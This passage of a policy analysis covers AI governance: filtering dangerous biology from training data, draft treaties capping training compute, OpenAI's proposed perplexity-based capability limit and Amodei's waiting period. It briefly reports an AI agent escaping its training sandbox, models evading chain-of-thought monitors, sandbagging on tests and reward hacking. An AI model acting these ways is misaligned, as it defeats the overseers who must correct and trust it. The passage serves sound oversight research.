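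For a hosted model, the developer can give the missing knowledge back to selected users. Roland and colleagues would switch on the virology module for people with a legitimate need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a database that the model can access only when trusted users are using it, which would work because a filtered model can still use information supplied to it as text. Either method would let the vaccine researcher work normally, but she would first have to prove who she is, as she does under restricted release. Neither helps with an open-weight model, because the developer can't publish the module or the database for some people only.

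### Rediscovering the missing knowledge

People used other knowledge to work out everything that a filter removes, and a model able to do original research might do the same. If so, filtering would only delay the danger, and the delay would shrink as models improved.

Part of this argument is well supported, since AI systems already produce original research, most clearly in mathematics. But skill at proofs is only indirect evidence that a model could reconstruct virology, because reasoning alone is enough to check a proof but not to find out how a mutation affects a virus, which someone has to measure.

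The experiments on sequence models so far suggest that missing biology mostly can't be inferred from the biology that remains. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, their models became worse mainly at those families, and knowing the others did little to help. The signals that Wei and colleagues found in Evo 2 are evidence against this conclusion, but they were too weak to be of much practical use. All of these models predict sequences and can't form a hypothesis, read a paper or plan an experiment, so they are poor guides to what an AI acting as a researcher could do.

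The three studies from 2026 that compared models of different sizes all found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from any text, while large ones improve by learning the details of a subject, which they can't do once texts on that subject are removed. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. GPT-2 is a mild precedent, since it picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents even though its developers had tried to train it on English alone.

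Nobody has tested filtering on a model anywhere near the frontier. The Deep Ignorance models were the largest language models in these experiments, and each took about 3 × 10²² operations to train, roughly a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V3 took. They could answer exam questions only moderately well and had not been trained to follow instructions. A filter that keeps such a model from learning facts may or may not stop a far stronger one from helping with an experiment. The claim that a frontier model could rebuild a missing field by reasoning is also an inference. Testing it would require training a frontier model on filtered data and seeing how much it could work out.

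An attacker's model might not need to rediscover much of what a filter removes, because most of it is in published papers. The Deep Ignorance tests are direct evidence that a filtered model can use such material when given it. Where the literature has gaps, an attacker with a laboratory could run experiments and ask the model to interpret the results. This would draw on the model's general ability to work out why an experiment failed, which no filter in these studies was designed to remove.

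Filtering still makes misuse slower and more visible. A model that has to look things up or reason at length about a forbidden subject leaves a longer record than one that answers from memory. Rathi and Radford expect this to help classifiers recognise dangerous requests, so for hosted models, filtering and monitoring may work better together than alone. With an open-weight model, nobody sees the record. To stop a downloaded model from recovering the filtered knowledge, its developer would have to make it worse at research in general. This would be a general capability cap, and it would affect every scientist who uses the model.

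## A draft treaty that caps training compute

One way to impose a general cap is to limit the number of operations used in training. Two laws in force refer to that number, but neither limits it.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to belong in the systemic-risk category. *Article 51* also lets the European Commission put a model trained with less compute in this category because of its capabilities. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

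Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them or keep them off the market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But it would have to block a particular model, and the size of the training run alone isn't grounds for doing so, so a developer that meets its duties may use 10²⁷ operations as freely as 10²⁵.

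California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, says the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work from pretraining to post-training. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly says developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The law does not make developers liable for what happens downstream, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

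A rough threshold does little harm in laws like these. If it is too low, some developers write reports about harmless models, and if it is too high, the EU can still classify a dangerous model individually. Errors do more harm in a ban, because they either forbid useful work or allow the model the ban was meant to stop.

### What the draft would prohibit

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on large training runs, starting at a hundredth of California's threshold. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI is mainly worried about AI that escapes human control,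 but it lists biological weapons and cyberattacks among the lesser risks that a halt would also reduce.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. It also bans post-training above 10²³, and it counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² would need no permission.

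The time these runs take depends on the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but training runs operate well below that. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so reaching 10²² operations takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. A large data centre, with many more chips, would reach the same total much sooner.

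| Operations | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring above this | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | No post-training above this | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | No training above this | 5 years | 7 hours |

MIRI itself calculates that 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. It assumes the chips run at 50 per cent of full speed and use 8-bit numbers, which they handle about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Less precise numbers would save time but wouldn't get a developer round the limit, because the draft counts the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

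The draft's limit on hardware is based on these times. Owners could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents wherever they liked, but a larger cluster would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Such a laboratory could train small models unobserved but would need years to break the ban. The draft also treats chips as one cluster if they share a site or a fast enough connection, so the owner of a data centre couldn't escape monitoring by dividing it into groups of 16.

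### Why the limit is below existing models

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, so both runs would have exceeded the limit several times over. MIRI set the limit so low partly because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and it considers setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low. It also expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, better methods will make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable, potentially much more so.

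MIRI wants AI development to stop before a dangerous model exists, because governments would then have to control how people run that model as well as how developers train new ones. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships. The draft AI treaty is milder in that it would not require anyone to delete a model.

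People could therefore keep using existing versions of ChatGPT and similar services. The draft encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The body administering the agreement could also authorise training runs above the limit for purposes it judged safe, including self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The vaccine researcher would keep her current assistant, but nobody could train a much better general one for her.

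Some research meant to make models safer would need permission too. The models in the Deep Ignorance experiments each took about 3 × 10²² operations to train, three times the monitoring threshold, so inspectors from two governments would have had to approve the work. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, but the researchers would still have to request one.

Leaving existing models alone was easier to defend when MIRI wrote the draft. MIRI judged that the AI systems of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough for their use to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Anthropic now uses its new models in research to improve later ones. A treaty signed today on the same terms would leave those models running. By MIRI's reasoning, governments would then have to restrict how people use them, so a cap adopted this late would also require monitoring use.

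The cap would also do little about misuse of open-weight models that people already have. Training missing biology knowledge back into such a model takes very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens, which took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, assuming the same number of operations per token as in their original training. An attacker could use a hundred times as much compute and still be below the monitoring threshold. The draft would protect against misuse almost entirely by preventing developers from training stronger models.

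### How a compute cap ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, for example by improving the design of the network or the choice of training data. MIRI uses a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer who used 10²⁴ operations, the limit, in five years would get a model that would take 3⁵, or 243, times as many operations to train now. That is about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice California's threshold.

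To keep capability constant instead, regulators would have to lower the limit every year. After five years the limit would be about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level at which monitoring would start under the draft. A group with 16 unmonitored H100s could perform that many in about a week.

The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay on how to prevent superintelligence, cites a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, measured on image recognition. The fivefold and tenfold rates below are assumptions chosen to show the effect of faster progress.

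| Yearly fall in operations needed | What 10²⁴ operations achieve after five years, in today's operations | Operations then needed to match a 10²⁴ model of today | Time for that on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²² | 19 days |
| Threefold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7 days |
| Fivefold | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 14 hours |
| Tenfold | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁹ | 26 minutes |

Rates above three are worth considering because the 2024 estimate describes a period when people did nearly all AI research, and developers now have increasingly capable models to help them. An average also hides sudden jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors who planned for a steady threefold fall each year would have little warning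 of a similar advance.

The table may exaggerate what a small cluster could do, because some improvements probably help large training runs more than small ones. But MIRI thinks a halt might have to continue for decades, and a fixed limit of 10²⁴ would last that long only if the figures were wrong by a wide margin.

Aguirre also cites an estimate that the cost of achieving the same computing performance has fallen by about 30 per cent a year. If the price of the $500,000 cluster fell at that rate, it would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. The draft's hardware limit, which now affects hardly any individuals, would then apply to equipment that many hobbyists could afford.

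### Why the draft also bans research

Because of this ageing, the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research into methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across sites outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing those chips. Some of this research could continue under government monitoring, but nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish the rest.

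MIRI considers restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but sees no alternative. If regulators limited only compute, developers could keep improving their methods until consumer computers were enough for dangerous AI. It isn't clear that anyone could monitor those computers, and MIRI thinks doing so would be wrong even if it worked. The research ban is therefore partly meant to avoid the kind of surveillance that Bostrom's imagined government needed.

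An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricted more research. It applied to research that made AI more efficient to train or use, and to all work on kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later draft restricts research only if it would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This is easier to accept but vaguer. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether an improvement to a drug discovery model might also improve general models.

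The research ban makes the cap depend on controlling knowledge as well as scarce hardware. A better training method may fit on a page, so it is easier to hide than a large data centre. Szilard's imaginary ban had the further problem of revealing that there was a secret to find. AI researchers already know that better methods exist, because they find some every year. MIRI argues that large improvements must still be possible, because people learn from far less data than current AI does.

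MIRI argues that the ban could work because it would affect few people. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to this research. It says that most of them want to obey the law and keep a job, and that cutting off funding and publication alone would therefore achieve a lot.

The draft treaty's precedents are not very encouraging. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional. The United States also used its arms export rules to restrict private cryptography until 1996. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, voluntarily agreed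 not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA, but no large industry depended on the results.

Even an imperfectly enforced ban would be useful. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a run of 10²² operations could then produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. If the ban slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the same improvement would take more than 11 years. The draft seems to allow for imperfect enforcement, since the body that administers the treaty would test models from monitored runs for signs of unexpected progress and adjust the limits accordingly.

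### The Miotti treaty and Aguirre's double limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which is older than MIRI's draft, would also ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and it would regulate AI from 10²¹ operations upwards. Unlike MIRI's draft, it would require countries to ban the possession and use of systems above the 10²⁴ limit. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the treaty as written would have made it illegal to run a model that millions of people were already using.

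The treaty doesn't ban research into better methods. Instead, its members would meet at least once a year to review the limit. The treaty describes the limit as an imperfect proxy that will need updating as methods improve. Researchers could keep working, but the limit would eventually fall to what ordinary computers can do, which is the problem shown in the table above. The treaty also defines an operation as a 32-bit one. Developers mostly train with less precise numbers, so a developer could argue that its operations don't count, a loophole that MIRI's definition closes.

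*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) presents the cap as one of three measures. The other two are an international consortium to bring advanced AI under democratic oversight and a requirement that companies show the risk of human extinction is acceptably low before building powerful systems. Miotti expects the cap to leave the vast majority of AI innovation unaffected. This was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, when many more developers train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

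Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, would set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations. No AI system had reached that figure when he published the essay in February 2025. He would also cap the speed at which a system may run at 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Developers would have to report their figures once a system reached 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ operations a second.

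| | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Aguirre | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ |
| Reporting or regulation starts | 10²¹ | 10²⁵ | 10²² |
| Running models | No use of models above the training limit | At most 10²⁰ operations a second | Existing models may run on verified chips |
| Research on better methods | No specific ban | No specific ban | Partly prohibited |

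Many recent models give better answers when they use more computation on a question, so a developer who can't train a larger model can improve its existing model's answers by running it for longer. MIRI acknowledges that this trend could weaken its draft treaty. Aguirre's limit on running speed addresses this gap, but it is too high to affect ordinary misuse, because a single hacker or biologist would never need 100,000 chips for one task. It would restrain very large systems doing research at great speed.

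Without a research ban, progress at a threefold yearly rate would close the thousandfold gap between the two training limits in about six years, and MIRI's limit would then permit the kind of model that Aguirre's forbids today. Aguirre concedes that compute limits would get harder to maintain and might lose their relevance. He hopes they would gain time, and relies on other rules for dangerous models below the limit. Companies would be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and regulators would license models according to their abilities. He suggests, for example, that an expert virology system should probably face stricter scrutiny even if it were narrow and not autonomous.

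### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The virology system illustrates a common objection to all of these limits, which is that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Aguirre himself calls compute a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk. Better data or methods can make a model more capable without extra compute, and a small model that can explain how to make a virus more transmissible may be more dangerous than a far larger one that writes excellent software.

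The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, states that thresholds and tests should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. It also says regulators should adjust the compute threshold as methods and hardware improve, and add other measures of capability. If the compute figure is misleading, the Commission can examine the model itself. A treaty between rivals has less room for such judgement, because each side would suspect the other of using exceptions to get ahead.

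MIRI replies that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. A developer can estimate in advance how many operations training will take, and inspectors can check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they run. A numerical limit also leaves less room for disputes about what the parties meant. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The size of an explosion is an incomplete measure of a weapon's danger, as compute is of a model's, but the limit was meant to hold back development of the largest warheads.

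This reply is good enough for MIRI's main purpose. The systems MIRI fears most are very general and need a lot of compute with current methods, so a low limit would probably delay them, though it would also stop many harmless models. The reply is weaker when the danger is someone using AI to make a pathogen. Small, specialised biology models can be useful to an attacker, and MIRI's draft encourages narrow scientific applications. A government that adopted the cap to prevent biological attacks would still need other protections, such as checks on who orders DNA.

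### Whether rivals would sign

No government has adopted any of these proposals. MIRI accepts that the political will doesn't exist. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The US government has recently shown little sign that it would agree to such a treaty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Politico report that President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax" and that his government opposes international regulation because it might hinder innovation. The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body might one day help verify a cap, but it would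 not impose one.

MIRI answers that leaders would act in their own interest if they understood the danger, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country. Aguirre makes a similar argument from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union came to see that neither could win a nuclear war and agreed to reduce their weapons. But both governments had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast. MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss, or a surge of public support for regulation might change minds.

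The draft also gives countries reasons to join. Members could buy AI chips and keep using them under monitoring, while sales of chips and chipmaking machines to non-members would be refused by default. A country that still tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its facilities. MIRI argues that states might attack such a project even without a treaty, and that agreed inspections and procedures would make an attack less likely. But the countries best able to defy the ban include some with nuclear weapons, and a strike on one of their data centres could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent.

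Smaller countries might object that the Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. In the earlier version, 15 countries had seats on the council, ten of them elected, and it decided most matters by majority vote. MIRI says the change reflects who has power over AI. But a French or Indian laboratory would need permission from the United States and China for any training run above 10²² operations.

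Countries that signed would still be tempted to cheat or leave. A member must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, but one that broke the agreement openly could use its existing chips at once. At 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit. Having countries destroy their chips might lengthen that to a decade or more, but MIRI decided against it because the chips are so useful for running existing models. It is relying instead on inspectors to notice a violation and on governments to react quickly.

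MIRI doesn't expect countries to adopt the whole draft at once. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for things like attacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips and research at home. They would then exchange information about their most capable systems and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after these steps. If the steps took four years and training methods kept getting three times as efficient each year, a treaty that started with a limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit models as capable as those that take about 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today.

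## OpenAI's proposed limit on measured capability

A treaty that limits the number of computing operations allows more capable systems every year, because researchers keep learning to do more with the same number. OpenAI wants to limit the systems' capability instead. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may surpass people. That same month Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a rival plan that would slow companies down without capping capability.

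### Two principles and no number

OpenAI's proposal rests on two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it crosses each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models themselves do, as opposed to what users do with them. In this kind of monitoring, software reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and checks for signs that the model is about to do something its developer wouldn't want.

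Altman and Brockman worry more about losing control of AI than about misuse. They want to keep building smarter AI, and credit AI with helping people find treatments and defend against cyberattacks. But *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI, which does what its makers intend, "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. If they are right, an AI's good behaviour alone would never justify removing the limit.

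OpenAI's post does not specify who would check that companies comply or what would happen to one that didn't. According to Constantin, OpenAI thinks society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, commented that the post was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His comment is fair to the post as it stands, because a limit that loosens as confidence in safety grows restrains a company only as much as the company wants if nobody outside the companies has the power to decide when confidence is high enough.

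OpenAI offers some evidence that it would accept a competitive disadvantage. In September an AI agent broke out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was training it. The company says it responded by suspending training and tests of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious companies aren't left behind.

OpenAI prefers to track progress towards a limit with perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman describe it as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". However, the scale has no obvious human level, because people rarely put numerical probabilities on the next word, and someone who predicts text badly may still be an excellent mathematician. Perplexity can therefore rank models against one another, but it can't measure how far a model is ahead of people.

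### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, a tester takes text it has never seen and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the rest of the calculation: take the natural logarithm of each probability, change its sign, and average the results. For a text of N tokens,

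log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 per cent. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, or about 2.15, which is equivalent to choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens on average. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero, but no model can achieve this because some of what people write is unpredictable.

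A good predictor can also compress text, since likely tokens can have short codes. A token with a probability of one half needs one bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth needs three. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that training better compressors is the main source of new and surprising abilities in AI. He proposed perplexity as a shared measure on 22 November, eight days before Altman and Brockman's post, and published the scores of OpenAI's base models on code that was not in their training data.

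| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki reports or expects | Typical probability given to the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 1.43 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | 1.31 |
| Below 0.80 | Current models | Above 45% | Below 1.15 |
| About 0.76 | Notable mathematics begins | 47% | 1.10 |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities | 50% to 51% | 0.98 to 1.01 |

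The last two columns are calculated from the scores, assuming the scores are per-token averages, as Raschka describes. Small differences in score compound over a long text. If a model's score falls from 0.76 to 0.69, the probability it gives to a typical passage of 100 tokens rises by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100.

### Where the first limit might go

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the paragraph containing Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once models score between 0.68 and 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be and says companies may not be testing for them. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse in that range, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before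 crossing it, such as developing a successor to software that reads a model's chain of thought.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, found that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor through their chain of thought. This is some evidence that limiting how low a model's perplexity can go would also limit one cause of monitoring failure.

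However, nobody knows where on the scale a dangerous ability would appear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which score. Pachocki extrapolated his range from a few models, and a limit at 0.70 would be a guess about where to start being careful.

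*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists other weaknesses, which Pachocki acknowledges. Different companies' scores are hard to compare, testers can't infer from a score what a model can do, and the score leaves out progress made outside pretraining. The lowest achievable score is also unknown. Close to that minimum, a tiny improvement in prediction might bring a large gain in ability, and regulators would have little room between one limit and the next.

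Limiting perplexity has an advantage over limiting compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A compute limit at that level would have allowed them. A limit on log-perplexity applies regardless of how many operations a model took to train, so better training data or a better network design would bring a developer closer to the limit instead of helping it avoid the limit. An employee of METR who writes as Tenobrus considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

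A limit of this kind would do almost nothing about the misuse that companies worry about today. Fable 5 already needs classifiers to stop it from helping with dangerous biology, and a first limit set above the level of current models would not restrict it. A score on code is also a poor measure of a model's ability in virology. A developer could filter dangerous biology out of a model's training data without changing its code score much, and the limit would treat that model the same as one trained on unfiltered data.

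### What companies can gain after pretraining

Log-perplexity measures only the base model, before post-training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models barely improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

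Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared some of OpenAI's older models using Anthropic's index of overall capability. The index scores appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report, and the log-perplexities appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary.

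| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Anthropic calculates the index internally, so outsiders can't check it, but OpenAI's flat curve from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 supports the same conclusion.

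These comparisons show that post-training matters, but not how much progress would continue under a limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate this from open-weight models, whose perplexity anyone can measure. He used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. These were all the reasoning models for which he could find both the base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine.

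Ivanov then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's index score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model. The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At constant perplexity, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so the improvement at constant perplexity was 52 per cent of that rate (interval 35 to 75 per cent).

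If the same rates held under a limit, companies whose base models had reached it would keep improving their models at about half speed. In two years, uncapped models would gain 26.6 points, which would take capped models almost four years; they would gain only 13.8 in two. Ivanov therefore concludes that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress. He adds that this would be better than no slowdown, and that half speed may even be the right speed. But OpenAI proposes a limit that companies don't cross until they have adequate safeguards. If capability kept growing at half speed, models might gain a dangerous ability before those safeguards were ready.

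Ivanov is unsure that his result applies to closed models, and it could be wrong in either direction. The developers of these 19 models were free to improve pretraining, so they had no special reason to focus elsewhere. Under a limit, a company would move its researchers and chips to post-training and longer reasoning, which would probably speed up progress there. This is why he writes "at most". On the other hand, developers of open-weight models can train them on the answers of stronger closed models, while the leading company has no stronger model to learn from. If that explains part of the 6.9 points, closed models at the frontier might improve more slowly at a fixed perplexity. A formula fitted to 19 models can't separate these effects, and no company has yet worked under such a limit.

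Kaplan thinks the shift to post-training would also be dangerous. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. A model can learn to satisfy the grader in ways its developer never intended. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore push companies towards the part of training most likely to produce a misaligned model. This is a serious objection to any limit based only on log-perplexity, but Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he could accept it and keep his proposal.

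### Comparing scores and cheating on them

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, and the negative logarithms of each model's token probabilities add up to 12. If one company's software splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other's splits it into 15, the first model scores 1.0 and the second scores 0.8. On OpenAI's scale, that difference is about the distance from GPT-3.5 to current models, and it is caused entirely by how the text is split.

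Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference is easy. They are right about the adjustment. If the sentence has 60 characters, dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models 0.2. Davidmanheim also argues that a company that wants a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

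The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not the scores themselves. A common test would need text that no company had trained on, and keeping it out of training data would take some care. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov's results suggest that this matters little, because he measured perplexity on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and got similar results for each.

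Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change.

The limit is also open to deliberate cheating. Most tests reward a high score, but a company that wanted to continue past this limit would try to make its model look worse. Larsen et al. and Ivanov both give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single such token in the test makes its log-perplexity infinite. No perplexity limit would stop this model, however capable it was at everything else.

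A tester would notice that trick at once, but Kaplan worries that companies could find subtler ones, such as changing how they train the model or format the test, that worsen the score but barely reduce the model's abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, agreed that this must be easy. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotaged its own score. Larsen and colleagues similarly think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that the model is safe.

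The number is probably good enough for companies that want to keep an agreement and need to know how close they are to the limit, but rivals who expect one another to cheat would also need inspectors who can examine the model and how the company trained it. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. It would be harder for a model to look weak on all of these at once, though one that recognises tests might deliberately do badly on some.

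### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's plan, an outline for American legislation, would regulate what companies do with a new model and how soon. It includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor with little human involvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

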